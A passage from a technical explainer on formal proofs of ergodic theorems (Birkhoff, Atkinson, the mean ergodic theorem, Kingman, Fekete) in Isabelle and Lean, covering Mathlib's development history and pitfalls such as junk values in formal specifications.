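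The stronger lemma `limit_foTn_over_n` has the same conclusion but assumes only that the change f(Tx) − f(x) is integrable. For example, let f be the length of a stationary backlog that changes by at most 5 jobs per step. Its mean may be infinite, but the backlog after n steps, divided by n, still tends to zero. The changes over n steps add up to f(Tⁿx) − f(x), and this sum divided by n converges by Birkhoff's theorem. By Poincaré's theorem, the backlog returns below some fixed level infinitely often. The quotient tends to zero along those times, so its limit must be zero.

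A normalizing sequence is a sequence of positive numbers Bₙ for which Sₙf/Bₙ converges in distribution to something other than the constant 0, so Bₙ gives the typical size of the total. In *Theory Normalizing_Sequences*, Gouëzel proves that Bₙ grows at most like a power of n in any system that preserves a probability measure, even if f is only measurable. The total over 2n steps is the sum of two totals over n steps that have the same distribution, so doubling n multiplies Bₙ by at most a constant. The uninsured machine's total grows roughly like n log n, well within this limit.

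### Systems with infinite measure

In an ergodic system that preserves an infinite measure, the Birkhoff averages of every integrable function tend to zero almost everywhere. Lenci and Munday describe this as well known in *Pointwise convergence of Birkhoff averages for global observables* (2018). Gouëzel's four Birkhoff theorems do not cover this result because they all assume a finite measure, but it follows from Birkhoff's theorem for the induced map and Kac's formula.

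The repair queue from the previous section, in which every length has weight 1, illustrates the argument. Let f be a nonnegative integrable function. By Kac's formula, the mean time between visits to the empty state is infinite, so the time of the k-th visit, divided by k, tends to infinity. The total of f between two visits has a finite mean, so the total up to the k-th visit grows only in proportion to k. The total divided by the elapsed time therefore tends to zero.

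If f is 1 when the queue is empty and 0 otherwise, the theorem implies that the share of time with no jobs waiting tends to zero, even though the queue empties infinitely often by the recurrence theorem. If the queue starts empty, we expect it to be empty in about 160 of the first 10,000 steps (1.6%) and about 1,600 of the first million (0.16%). A workshop whose capacity exactly matches its workload will therefore have jobs waiting almost all the time.

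The number of visits to the empty state grows roughly like √n, but Lenci and Munday point out that dividing it by √n, or by any other function of n, gives no nontrivial limit along individual runs. Ratios of sums still converge. If f and g are integrable and the integral of g is not zero, then Sₙf/Sₙg tends to the ratio of their integrals for almost every starting point of a conservative ergodic system. So in the long run, the queue is empty about as often as it has exactly one job.

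Convergence in distribution is also still possible, but the entry includes a limit on how fast totals can grow in that case. Gouëzel proves that the normalizing sequence cannot grow exponentially in any conservative system. The proof formalizes the main theorem of *Growth of normalizing sequences in limit theorems for conservative maps* (Gouëzel, 2018), which also gives examples where the sequence grows like the exponential of a power of n, with an exponent just below 1.

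### Balances with mean zero

When the terms of a sum have mean zero, Birkhoff's theorem shows only that Sₙf/n tends to zero. Sₙf itself could still tend to infinity, for instance like √n. Atkinson's lemma rules this out. If f is integrable and f* = 0, then for every e > 0 and almost every x, the sum Sₙf(x) is in [0, e] for infinitely many n and in [−e, 0] for infinitely many n.

Gouëzel's proof tracks the state together with a running balance y, using the map (x, y) ↦ (Tx, y + f(x)). This map preserves the product of μ and length. The product measure is infinite, so Poincaré's theorem does not apply, and the main step is to prove that the map is still conservative. Suppose it is not. Then some set C of positive measure, with balances between −N and N, is disjoint from all its preimages. The preimages are also disjoint from each other, so the first n have total measure n times that of C. By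 Birkhoff's theorem, for any fixed r > 0 and large n, most balances change by less than rn in n steps. Most of the total measure of the first n preimages therefore lies in the strip where |y| ≤ rn + N. This is a contradiction, because for small enough r the strip's measure is too small.

So almost every run that starts with a balance near zero comes back near zero infinitely often. For almost every starting state, the sum also lands in [0, e]. Suppose instead that it never does from some set of states of positive measure, and consider runs that start there with a balance in [0, e/2]. Each return to the same states and the same range of balances changes the balance by at most e/2. The change cannot be in [0, e], so the balance falls at every return. This is impossible in a conservative system, for the same reason that a part cannot wear out in a stationary system.

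For the three-state machine, let f be `failed` minus 1/911. Then Sₙf is the number of failures minus n/911, which is a multiple of 1/911. If e is smaller than 1/911, the only such multiple in [0, e] is zero. So in almost every run, the share of failures so far is exactly 1/911 infinitely often.

The lemma also helps show how fast a quantity grows when we know only that it tends to infinity. Suppose a stock of spare parts tends to infinity in almost every run, the net inflow per step is integrable, and the system is ergodic. If the mean net inflow were zero or negative, the stock would keep returning to its starting level or below. So the mean is positive, which is Gouëzel's `birkhoff_positive_average`, and by Birkhoff's theorem the stock grows in proportion to time. According to Gouëzel, mathematicians have rediscovered the lemma many times, and it plays an important role in the study of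 random products of matrices.

The result does not extend to several balances at once. If three independent balances each go up or down by one with equal probability at every step, then almost surely each returns to its starting level infinitely often, but all three return at the same time only finitely many times.

A related result, `cohomologous_approx_cond_exp`, lets us write any integrable f as g + u − u∘T, with g as close to f* as we like at almost every point. For the three-state machine, we could charge an amount within 0.01 of 6.70 at every step and let a reserve, u, absorb the difference from the actual cost. Over n steps the reserve contributes only u(x) − u(Tⁿx) to the total. This is useful in proofs but impractical for accounting, because Gouëzel builds u from the lowest value that a Birkhoff sum will ever reach, which depends on the machine's entire future.

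### Reuse by others

Parts of this development are used outside ergodic theory. The statement of Birkhoff's theorem uses conditional expectation, which was originally part of Gouëzel's entry. The change log of *HOL/Analysis/Set_Integral.thy*, by Avigad, Hölzl and colleagues, shows that Hölzl moved it into HOL-Probability, where anyone working on probability in Isabelle can use it without the rest of the entry.

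In *The Laws of Large Numbers*, Eberl (2021) derived the strong law of large numbers from Birkhoff's theorem. The strong law states that if X₀, X₁, X₂, ... are independent, identically distributed and integrable, then their running averages converge to the expected value of X₀ with probability 1.

The derivation is short because Isabelle already had a proof that the shift is ergodic for such sequences. Eberl treats the whole sequence as one point ω of an infinite product space and lets f(ω) be its first entry, so the Birkhoff sum of f is the sum of the first n entries. By Birkhoff's theorem, the average converges to the conditional expectation of f, which equals the expected value because the shift is ergodic. Eberl then transfers the result from the product space back to the original variables. From the strong law he derives the weak law, in which the probability that the average differs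 from the expected value by more than ε tends to zero. He also applies the strong law to coin flips with success probability p.

In the acknowledgements, Eberl thanks Gouëzel for advice and adds, "I do not actually know any ergodic theory". Eberl could still use the library theorem, because that required understanding its statement but not its proof. In Eberl's own entry, the formal statement of the weak law is more reliable than the text above it. The text describes the distance between the average and X₀, which does not tend to zero unless X₀ is constant, whereas the theorem correctly uses the expected value of X₀.

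The strong law does not apply to the three-state machine because its states are not independent, so proving a claim about that machine still requires Birkhoff's theorem.

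## Proving a long-run average in Lean

Mathlib had von Neumann's theorem on long-run averages by May 2024, and Birkhoff's seems to have followed about two years later. Von Neumann's theorem, also called the mean ergodic theorem, is easier to prove because it concerns all runs together. It does not prove the claim about a single run of the three-state machine, but its proof forms a large part of a newer proof of Birkhoff's theorem.

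### The mean ergodic theorem

Mathlib's version, `ContinuousLinearMap.tendsto_birkhoffAverage_orthogonalProjection`, is about a Hilbert space, which is a complete vector space with an inner product. Let U be a continuous linear map from the space to itself that never makes a vector longer. Then for every vector v, the averages

(v + Uv + ... + Uⁿ⁻¹v)/n

converge to the orthogonal projection of v onto the subspace of fixed vectors, meaning those with Uw = w.

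The theorem doesn't mention a measure, but it can be applied to a measure-preserving map T through the operator Uf = f∘T on L²(μ), the space of functions whose squares are integrable. The UCLA lecture notes include a proof that U preserves the length of f, because T preserves μ. The fixed vectors of U are the invariant functions. For the three-state machine these are the constants, and the projection of `failed` is its integral, 1/911. So if Aₙ is the share of failures in the first n steps, the integral of (Aₙ − 1/911)² over all runs tends to zero.

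The proof starts with two kinds of vector. If v is fixed, every average equals v. If v = Uw − w, the sum telescopes to Uⁿw − w, so the average has length at most 2‖w‖/n. These two kinds are enough, because any vector z orthogonal to every Uw − w is itself fixed. To see this, take w = z, which gives ⟨Uz, z⟩ = ‖z‖². Then

‖Uz − z‖² = ‖Uz‖² − 2‖z‖² + ‖z‖² ≤ 0.

So every vector is the sum of a fixed vector and a limit of vectors of the form Uw − w. Convergence of the averages carries over to these limits because averaging never makes a vector longer. If two vectors are within ε of each other, so are their averages over n steps, for every n.

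Mathlib states the part that needs no inner product as a separate lemma for normed spaces. To apply the lemma, the user must supply a continuous projection onto the fixed vectors and prove that every vector the projection sends to zero is a limit of vectors of the form Uw − w.

### Why this does not settle a single run

A sequence of functions can converge in L² without converging at any point. Suppose a fleet has one machine for each point of [0, 1), and a monitor raises false alarms in rounds. In round k, the monitor divides the fleet into k equal groups and raises an alarm on one group at a time. At each step, 1/k of the machines have an alarm, so if we record an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0, the mean square over the fleet is 1/k, which tends to 0 as k grows. But every machine has an alarm once in every round, so its record never settles at 0.

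Birkhoff's theorem implies that Birkhoff averages of an integrable function can't behave like these records, which are not Birkhoff averages. The mean ergodic theorem alone does not rule out this behavior. Its proof bounds one average at a time, but a claim about a single run requires bounding all the averages at once. In the fleet, the alarm record is small in mean square at every late step, but its largest value over time is 1 on every machine.

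The mean ergodic theorem is enough to show that, in a fleet of three-state machines, the proportion whose failure rate to date exceeds 0.2% tends to zero. It does not imply that any one machine's rate eventually stays below 0.2%.

### From a workshop to a pull request

Work on Birkhoff's theorem in Lean began at a Lorentz Center workshop in July 2023, according to *Birkhoff's ergodic theorem in Lean 4*, an entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index. Marcello Seri, Marco Lenci and Guillaume Dubach worked under Gouëzel's supervision, and Oliver Butterley joined later. The proof was still unfinished on May 6, 2024, when Silberman asked in *Summer project* (2024) whether a student could take on the theorem. Butterley replied that the group made progress in bursts separated by long gaps.

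Lua Viana Reis joined that discussion and had a complete proof, with no `sorry`, by May 27. The proof follows the book *Conformal Fractals* by Przytycki and Urbański, and Viana Reis described it as mostly a weekend project. Like the Isabelle proof, it uses running maxima of Birkhoff sums. Lenci later explained that the Isabelle argument also suits Lean because, until its last few lines, it works with an explicit invariant set of exceptional points, so the user seldom has to manipulate statements about almost every point.

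Preparing the proof for Mathlib took much longer than writing it. In the thread *Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem*, Viana Reis (2024) asked in June 2024 how to contribute it, and in July 2025 Butterley opened pull request #26923 to add the main theorem. Both had other commitments, but the thread also records several technical obstacles.

Morrison and Gouëzel advised submitting one file at a time, since small contributions are easier to review. The supporting lemmas on sums and running maxima belonged in existing Mathlib files, where contributors are expected to prove lemmas in reasonable generality. Viana Reis had proved them only for real numbers, so Butterley generalized them. This took more work than expected because Mathlib lacked general versions of some fairly standard results.

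Viana Reis had also duplicated parts of Mathlib. The library already had the invariant sigma-algebra, as `MeasurableSpace.invariants`, and the lemma that if a ≤ b ≤ c, then |b| is at most the larger of |a| and |c|. Viana Reis had searched for this lemma with Lean's `exact?` command, but the search failed because the statement used a different notation for the maximum.

The 2024 proof assumed that f was both integrable and measurable, but in Mathlib an integrable function only has to agree almost everywhere with a suitably measurable one. Let f′ be such a measurable function, and let N be the null set where it differs from f. The Birkhoff averages of f and f′ from x agree for every n unless the orbit of x enters N. The points whose orbits enter N form the union of N, T⁻¹N, T⁻²N and so on. Each of these sets is null because T preserves μ, so their union is null. Butterley added this argument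 in June 2025, which let the final theorem assume only integrability. The argument is unnecessary in Isabelle, where `integrable` already includes measurability.

Meanwhile, a year of changes to Mathlib had broken the code. In May 2025 Butterley spent hours repairing it, searching the library's history to find out what had happened to old lemmas, and left three `sorry`s for Viana Reis to fill. Breakage like this is common. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes an archive in which AI agents keep Lean proofs compatible with new releases. One upgrade broke 100 of the archive's 143 projects, and another broke 3 of 148.

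### A proof that starts from the mean ergodic theorem

Viana Reis had doubted from the start that the short 2024 proof was the right one for Mathlib. A longer route would leave the library with more useful results, above all the full maximal inequality. In December 2025 Viana Reis described such a route in Kudryashov's thread *Birkhoff ergodic theorem* (2023), having already proved the maximal inequality in Lean. For an integrable f and any a > 0, it states that

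μ(some average of ‖f‖ exceeds a) ≤ ‖f‖₁/a,

where ‖f‖₁ is the integral of ‖f‖. This is the control over all averages at once that the mean ergodic theorem lacks.

The first step is to show that the functions whose averages converge almost everywhere form a closed set in L¹. For each starting point x, let Ωf(x) be the limsup of the distance between the averages of f over m and n steps, as m and n both tend to infinity. The averages form a Cauchy sequence exactly when Ωf(x) = 0. Suppose that the averages of g converge almost everywhere. Then Ωg = 0 almost everywhere, so by the triangle inequality

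Ωf ≤ Ω(f − g) + Ωg = Ω(f − g).

Ω(f − g) is at most twice the largest average of ‖f − g‖. By the maximal inequality, the set where Ωf > 2a therefore has measure at most ‖f − g‖₁/a. If we can choose such functions g as close to f as we like, that measure is zero. Taking a = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gives Ωf = 0 almost everywhere.

Viana Reis wanted to add Ω to Mathlib because the existing definitions didn't fit the argument. `CauchySeq` applies only at the last step, when Ωf is known to be zero, and `Tendsto` requires naming a limit that doesn't appear in the argument.

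The second step is to find enough functions whose averages converge. Invariant functions have constant averages. A coboundary is a function of the form g∘T − g. Its average over n steps is (g(Tⁿx) − g(x))/n, which tends to zero if g is bounded. Mathlib already has this fact as a lemma about the averages from x and from Tx. Viana Reis called this case trivial, but an unbounded g needs either an extra argument that g(Tⁿx)/n tends to zero almost everywhere or an approximation by bounded functions.

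The proof of the mean ergodic theorem shows that sums of invariant functions and coboundaries are dense in L². On a space of finite measure, L² is dense in L¹, and functions that are close in L² are also close in L¹, so these sums are dense in L¹ too. Since the set from the first step is closed, it contains every integrable function. In Mathlib the density argument was part of a longer proof, so Viana Reis planned to extract it as a separate result.

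This proves convergence but does not identify the limit. We can identify it by using the mean ergodic theorem again. On L², the projection onto the invariant functions is the conditional expectation on the invariant sigma-algebra. Averaging and conditional expectation never increase the L¹ norm, so convergence to the conditional expectation extends from L² to L¹. A sequence that converges both almost everywhere and in L¹ has the same limit in both senses, up to a null set.

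### Functions with values in a Banach space

A Banach space is a complete normed space. In ℝⁿ, convergence can be proved one coordinate at a time. This doesn't work when the measured quantity is the whole temperature profile along a machine part, because the profile has infinitely many coordinates, and each could converge without the profile converging as a whole.

The first step of the December proof works for functions with values in any Banach space, because it uses only norms and, at the end, completeness. The density argument fails if the values aren't in a Hilbert space, because the square-integrable functions then don't form a Hilbert space either. One can instead approximate f by functions with finitely many values, as in Gouëzel's 2023 argument from the previous section. The averages of these functions converge by the real-valued theorem, and the averages of f then converge because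 the set of functions with convergent averages is closed. This approximation needs f to be strongly measurable, at least up to a null set, and Mathlib's `Integrable` includes that condition.

Gouëzel's argument avoids the maximal inequality but needs an extra step if the system isn't ergodic. The long-run average of the error's norm can then vary between starting points, so a small mean does not make it small everywhere. But if the mean is ε, the long-run average is at most √ε outside a set of measure at most √ε. Gouëzel chose errors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which makes the measures of these exceptional sets summable. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost every point is then in only finitely many of them. Kudryashov had missed this step when trying to fill in the details. Ten days later, Gouëzel reported using the ergodic case of the argument to prove the strong law of large numbers for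 Banach-valued functions in Lean.

### What Lean users have now

In *Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem*, a problem for the lean-eval benchmark, Morrison writes that "Mathlib has Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem". The problem was not in the benchmark's catalog at the start of June 2026 but was online by July. Morrison's note does not give the theorem's Lean name, its hypotheses or the date it entered the library. Viana Reis was still planning a proof in late December 2025, so the theorem was most likely added in the first half of 2026. It's unclear whether the proof in Mathlib is the one from #26923 or the later one.

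Anyone relying on the theorem should therefore check it in their project's version of Mathlib. A search for results that mention both `birkhoffAverage` and conditional expectation should find it. In an older project, updating Mathlib to get the theorem may break other proofs.

Complete proofs also exist outside Mathlib. Reservoir lists Viana Reis's package, *BirkhoffErgodicThm*, which depends on one fixed version of Mathlib. Lean Pool includes a project called "Pointwise Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem". It is probably the same proof, since its original code used a version of Lean from around the time of Butterley's repairs. Lean Pool ran on Lean 4.34.0 by September 2026, and it accepts only proofs that contain no `sorry` and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

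Bourgain's theorem itself remained unsolved on the benchmark. It extends Birkhoff's theorem to averages taken at polynomial times, such as the squares 1, 4, 9, …, for functions in Lᵖ with p > 1. For another family of averages, *A blueprint for the formalization of norm-variation of multiple ergodic averages* (2026) reports a Lean proof that AI models wrote almost entirely within a week, from main statements that people had formalized by hand.

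### The Isabelle and Lean statements side by side

Atlas, a Lean project with files on probability theory, has a statement of Birkhoff's theorem close to Gouëzel's `birkhoff_theorem_AE_nonergodic`.

| Part of the statement | Isabelle | Lean, in Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| The map | Fixed by the locale | `(T : α → α)` |
| T preserves μ | Assumed in the locale `fmpt` | `(hT : MeasurePreserving T μ μ)` |
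| Size of the measure | Finite, from `fmpt` | `[IsProbabilityMeasure μ]` |
| Measured quantity | `f :: 'a ⇒ real` | `(g : α → ℝ)` |
| Integrability | `integrable M f` | `(hg : Integrable g μ)` |
| Almost every start | `AE x in M.` | `∀ᵐ ω ∂μ,` |
| Average | `birkhoff_sum f n x / n` | `birkhoffAverage ℝ T g n ω` |
| Limit | `real_cond_exp M Invariants f x` | `μ[g \| invariantMeasurableSpace m₀ T] ω` |

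The Lean statement is slightly narrower because it requires total measure 1. A user with some other finite measure has to rescale it first, which doesn't change the conditional expectation. But the statement is also slightly broader, since it accepts functions that are measurable only up to a null set.

Both limits use the invariant sigma-algebra, but Atlas defines its own copy instead of using Mathlib's `MeasurableSpace.invariants`. A user who wants to combine Atlas's theorem with Mathlib's lemmas about invariant sets must first prove that the two sigma-algebras are equal, which should be easy.

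Atlas also states convergence in L¹, as the claim that the integral of the distance between the average and its limit tends to zero. Lean's ordinary integral has the same junk value as Isabelle's, but it doesn't arise here because `hg` makes the distance integrable.

The documentation for Atlas shows its theorems without their proofs, so readers cannot tell from it whether the proofs are complete. In Lean, the command `#print axioms birkhoff_ergodic_theorem` lists everything the proof assumes, including `sorryAx` if any part is unfinished.

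### The machine's average in Lean

The claim that the three-state machine spends 1/911 of its time in Failed can be written out in full as follows.

```lean
inductive Mode | normal | degraded | failed
  deriving DecidableEq

instance : MeasurableSpace Mode := ⊤

def shift (ω : ℕ → Mode) : ℕ → Mode := fun n ↦ ω (n + 1)

noncomputable def failed (ω : ℕ → Mode) : ℝ :=
  if ω 0 = Mode.failed then 1 else 0

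theorem failed_share (μ : Measure (ℕ → Mode)) [IsProbabilityMeasure μ]
    (erg : Ergodic shift μ)
    (prob : μ {ω | ω 0 = Mode.failed} = 1 / 911) :
    ∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, Tendsto (fun n ↦ birkhoffAverage ℝ shift failed n ω)
      atTop (𝓝 (1 / 911))
```

The line beginning `instance` makes every set of states measurable. `Ergodic` requires the shift to preserve μ, so stationarity needs no separate hypothesis.

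With a theorem like the one in Atlas, proving `failed_share` only requires showing that the conditional expectation of `failed` is 1/911 almost everywhere. Gouëzel has proved the general fact behind this step in Isabelle for every ergodic system. In Lean, a user can derive it from Mathlib's results on functions invariant under ergodic maps.

The theorem does not mention the machine's transition table, so it also applies to the regular and bursty machines from the section on recurrence, which fail in 1/911 of their steps too. To get a claim about the three-state machine, a user must apply the theorem to the measure from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and prove `erg` and `prob` for that measure. An auditor should check that somebody has done so. If a typo changed `1 / 911` to `911` in `prob`, no probability measure would satisfy the hypotheses, and any conclusion would be provable.

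For this machine, the long-run average can also be proved without Birkhoff's theorem. The machine always moves from Failed to Normal, so it starts afresh after each failure, and the intervals between failures are independent even though the states are not. The intervals have mean 911, by the two linear equations solved in the section on recurrence. By the strong law of large numbers, which is in Mathlib, the time of the k-th failure divided by k tends to 911, so the share of failures tends to 1/911. This argument needs neither stationarity nor ergodicity, and it directly covers a machine that starts in Normal. However, the user must prove in Lean that the intervals are independent and identically distributed, and the argument fails for systems that don't restart in this way.

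## Proving a growth rate: Kingman's subadditive theorem

Birkhoff's theorem applies to quantities that add up over time, such as failures and costs. The logarithm of an error's growth adds up if the error is a single number, but satisfies only an inequality if the error has several components. Kingman's theorem shows that this inequality is enough for a long-run rate to exist.

Suppose the robot arm's error has two components, and every step multiplies it by the matrix A with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). Each step halves both components and adds the old second component to the first. An error of (0, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), then (1, 0.25), (0.75, 0.125) and (0.5, 0.0625). The error grows at first, but in the long run each step roughly halves it.

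The norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Here ‖A‖ is about 1.207, and its logarithm is about 0.188. Adding this logarithm over n steps, as a Birkhoff sum does, gives an upper bound of 0.188n on the logarithm of the growth. This bound is correct but weak, because it allows the error to grow by 21% at every step, and A cannot stretch the same error by 21% twice in a row. The errors that A stretches most are mostly in the second component, and A moves much of them into the first, which the next step halves. So the norm of A² is only 1.059, while ‖A‖² is 1.457.

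### Subadditive cocycles

If the matrix depends on the state, let A(x) be the matrix for state x, and let u(n, x) be the logarithm of the norm of the product A(Tⁿ⁻¹x)···A(Tx)A(x). Like Birkhoff sums, these logarithms satisfy the inequality from the background section that defines a subadditive cocycle:

u(n+m, x) ≤ u(n, x) + u(m, Tⁿx).

The first term on the right covers the first n steps, and the second covers the m steps after that. Karlsson gives further examples, including the number of distinct places a random walk visits in n steps. This number is subadditive because a place visited in both parts of the walk counts only once. If a walk on the integers moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, its first step always reaches a new place, but in the long run it reaches only about 0.2 new places per step.

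Gouëzel calls these families subcocycles in *Theory Kingman*. In the locale `mpt`, `subcocycle u` means that each function u(n) is integrable and that the inequality holds at every point for all n and m. Often we know the inequality only almost everywhere. In that case, the lemma `subcocycle_AE` gives a subcocycle that agrees with u almost everywhere. For n ≥ 2, its value at x is the smaller of u(n, x) and the lowest total over all ways of splitting the n steps in two. The new family is subadditive everywhere by construction. Outside a null set, no split gives a total below u(n, x), so the value there is still u(n, x).

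The definition also requires u(n, x) to be a real number, which is a problem if a product of matrices can be zero. The matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) has norm 0.5, and its square is zero. Mathlib sets log 0 = 0 by convention, so u(1) = log 0.5 and u(2) = 0. This violates subadditivity because 0 is greater than 2 log 0.5.

The logarithm can also have mean −∞ when very small factors are common enough, and then u(n) is not integrable. PlanetMath's *Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem* avoids this problem by requiring only the positive part of u(1) to be integrable. An Isabelle user can get the same generality by truncation, which replaces u(n, x) with the larger of u(n, x) and −Kn for each positive integer K, taking log 0 to be −∞. Each truncated family is real-valued, integrable and still subadditive. If they all have long-run rates, then u(n, x)/n also converges, possibly to −∞.

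### Fekete's lemma

By Fekete's lemma, if a sequence of numbers satisfies a(n+m) ≤ a(n) + a(m) for all n and m, then a(n)/n tends to the infimum of a(1)/1, a(2)/2, a(3)/3 and so on. The infimum is the largest number less than or equal to all of them, or −∞ if there is none.

Karlsson's proof is short. Suppose first that the infimum L is finite, and choose M with a(M)/M ≤ L + ε. Any n is k blocks of length M plus a remainder r smaller than M, so

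a(n) ≤ k·a(M) + a(r).

We now divide by n and let n grow. The ratio k/n tends to 1/M, and a(r)/n tends to zero because a(r) takes at most M different values. So a(n)/n is eventually at most L + 2ε. It is never below L, and ε was arbitrary, so it converges to L. If the infimum is −∞, the same argument shows that a(n)/n eventually falls below any given level.

For the matrix A, let a(n) = log ‖Aⁿ‖. Then a(3) is about −0.261. Since 100 steps are 33 blocks of three plus one more step, a(100) is at most 33 × (−0.261) + 0.188, or about −8.4. The actual value is about −64, so the bound is crude, but it proves that the error has shrunk.

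The quotients a(n)/n need not fall steadily. If a(n) is 0 for even n and 1 for odd n, the sequence is subadditive, but its quotients are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on.

In Isabelle, the theory `Fekete` in Gouezel's entry proves the lemma as `subadditive_converges_ereal`, using the extended reals, which include −∞. A version for real numbers, `subadditive_converges_bounded`, requires the quotients to have a lower bound. The theory also covers sequences that become subadditive only after some point, and sequences that are additive up to an error of at most C. For the latter, a(k) is within C of k times the limit for every k. A multiplicative version allows zeros and leads to `spectral_radius_limit`, the theorem that the nth root of ‖Aⁿ‖ converges to the spectral radius of A. For a constant matrix, this already gives the growth rate. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue,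 which is 0.5 for A, so the rate is log 0.5, or about −0.693.

mathlib's *Convergence of subadditive sequences*, from the documentation for the older Lean 3, has the lemma as `subadditive.tendsto_lim`. Lean 4 spells the name with a capital S. The lemma requires the quotients to be bounded below, and it calls the limit `Subadditive.lim`. Mathlib defines this limit as a real infimum, which has the junk value 0 for a set with no lower bound. For a(n) = −n², the quotients tend to −∞ but `Subadditive.lim` is 0.

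Because T preserves μ, the functions u(m, x) and u(m, Tⁿx) have the same integral over x. The integral of u(n, x) is therefore a subadditive sequence in n, so by Fekete's lemma, dividing it by n gives a sequence that converges to its infimum. Gouëzel calls this limit `subcocycle_avg_ereal u`.

### The theorem in Isabelle

Kingman's theorem extends this convergence from the means to individual orbits. The following versions all assume `subcocycle u`. In the table, "average" means `subcocycle_avg_ereal u`.

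| Theorem | Locale | Average must be above −∞ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kingman_theorem_AE_nonergodic_ereal` | `fmpt` | No | For almost every x, u(n, x)/n converges to an invariant limit, which may be −∞ |
| `kingman_theorem_nonergodic` | `fmpt` | Yes | The limit is finite almost everywhere and integrable, and convergence also holds in L¹ |
| `subcocycle_lim_avg` | `fmpt` | Yes | The integral of the limit is the average |
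| `kingman_theorem_AE_ereal` | `ergodic_pmpt` | No | For almost every x, u(n, x)/n converges to the average |
| `kingman_theorem` | `ergodic_pmpt` | Yes | The same, with a finite limit and also in L¹ |

A limit of −∞ means the decay is faster than exponential. For example, let V be the operator that replaces a continuous function on [0, 1] with its running integral from 0. If the size of a function is its largest absolute value, the norm of Vⁿ is 1/n!. The logarithm of this norm divided by n is about −1.5 for n = 10 and −3.6 for n = 100, and it decreases without bound as n grows.

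A specification for such a system can easily go wrong if it uses `subcocycle_avg u`, Gouëzel's real-valued version of the average. This version is more convenient in calculations, but it has the junk value 0 when the true average is −∞. Decay stated as `subcocycle_avg u < 0` is therefore false for V, even though the norm of Vⁿ shrinks faster than exponentially. Despite its name, the lemma `subcocycle_avg_finite` proves only that the average is below +∞, so it does not rule out −∞.

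The limit function has a junk value too. `subcocycle_lim_ereal u` is 0 everywhere if no suitable limit exists, which can happen when u is not a subcocycle. An auditor who sees either function in a specification should look for a proof of `subcocycle u`.

The file also proves that if u and v are subcocycles, so is the larger of the two at each n and x, and its limit is the larger of their limits. A requirement that two errors both decay can therefore be stated as a claim about one subcocycle. If the system is not ergodic, the average rate of the larger one can exceed the average rates of both u and v. For example, suppose u has rate +1 on half of the machines and −1 on the rest, and v has the opposite rates. Both averages are 0, but the larger of the two has rate +1 on every machine.

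Gouëzel proves that if T is invertible, u(n, T⁻ⁿx) is a subcocycle for T⁻¹ and has the same limit. This is the growth over the n steps that end at x, so measuring backward from the present gives the same long-run rate as measuring forward. Gouëzel remarks that the result follows from the ergodic decomposition on standard probability spaces. The formal proof does not use that theorem, which Isabelle appears to lack. It takes the conditional expectation of each u(n) on the invariant sigma-algebra and shows that these expectations, divided by n, converge to the same limit. They are constant along orbits, so reversing time does not change them.

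### The proof, block by block

Gouëzel follows Steele's proof in *Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem* (1989) and considers it arguably the simplest known. Let l(x) be the liminf of u(n, x)/n, meaning the smallest value that the quotients approach infinitely often. By definition, the quotients cannot fall below l(x) by a fixed margin infinitely often, so it remains to show that their limsup is at most l(x).

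The proof first reduces to the case where u is nonpositive. Applying subadditivity one step at a time shows that u(n, x) is at most the Birkhoff sum of u(1), so subtracting that sum from u leaves a nonpositive subcocycle. By Birkhoff's theorem, this sum divided by n converges almost everywhere, so it is enough to prove the result for the subcocycle. From here on, u is nonpositive, so dropping the last part of an orbit can only increase the upper bound.

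Next, l is constant along almost every orbit. Subadditivity gives u(n+1, x) ≤ u(1, x) + u(n, Tx). Dividing by n + 1 and letting n grow shows that l(x) ≤ l(Tx), so l never decreases along an orbit. Because T preserves the measure, l(x) and l(Tx) have the same distribution, so they must be equal for almost every x.

Let ε > 0 and set the target F(x) = l(x) + ε. (If l(x) can be −∞, the proof replaces l(x) with the larger of l(x) and −K, for a large K.) The quotients come arbitrarily close to l(x), so for almost every x there is some n with u(n, x) < nF(x). For a fixed N, call x good if some n ≤ N satisfies this inequality, and bad otherwise.

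We can now cut the orbit into blocks. If the current point is good, the next block is the shortest one that meets the target, which has at most N steps. If the point is bad, the next block is a single step. Then the same rule applies to the point where that block ends. A good block of length t contributes at most tF(x), because F has the same value everywhere on the orbit. A bad step contributes at most 0, which is at most F(x) + |F(x)|. Adding up the blocks gives

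u(n, x) ≤ nF(x) + |F(x)|·(number of bad points among the first n) + N|F(x)|.

The last term is needed because the final block may extend beyond time n. The proof drops this unfinished block, which leaves fewer than N steps uncovered.

Applying Birkhoff's theorem to the function that is 1 at bad points and 0 elsewhere shows that the share of bad points along the orbit converges to some p(x). The limsup of u(n, x)/n is therefore at most F(x) + |F(x)|p(x). If l is −0.5, ε is 0.01 and 1% of the orbit is bad, this bound is about −0.485.

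As N grows, the set of bad points shrinks to a null set. The integral of p is the measure of that set, so it tends to zero. Along a suitable sequence of N, p(x) therefore tends to zero for almost every x, and the limsup is at most F(x). Letting ε tend to zero and K to infinity completes the argument.

The formal version of the nonpositive case, `kingman_theorem_AE_aux1`, takes more than two hundred lines, compared with under fifty for the core of Poincaré's theorem. It also uses Birkhoff's theorem once unnecessarily, to prove that l is below +∞, which already follows from u never being positive.

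Karlsson's proof establishes Birkhoff's theorem along the way instead of assuming it. It relies on a lemma of F. Riesz about finite sequences of numbers. Call a term a leader if it starts a run of consecutive terms, possibly just itself, with a negative sum. By the lemma, the leaders sum to at most zero. In the sequence 3, −1, 2, −4, 1, the leaders are −1, 2 and −4, which sum to −3. Karlsson applies the lemma to the changes in u(n, x) as the starting point moves along the orbit. The resulting inequality, due to Derriennic, replaces the maximal inequality. Karlsson's version assumes that the average is above −∞, so it is less general than the Isabelle theorem, but it would suit a library without a proof of Birkhoff's theorem.

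### Finding the value of the limit

The block argument shows only that a limit exists. To connect the limit with the average, Gouëzel proves upper and lower bounds on the integral of the limit.

For the upper bound, fix N and cut the orbit into blocks that all have length N. We could start the first full block at time 0, 1, 2 or any time up to N − 1. Each choice bounds u(n, x) by a sum of values of u(N) taken every N steps. Averaging over the N choices gives

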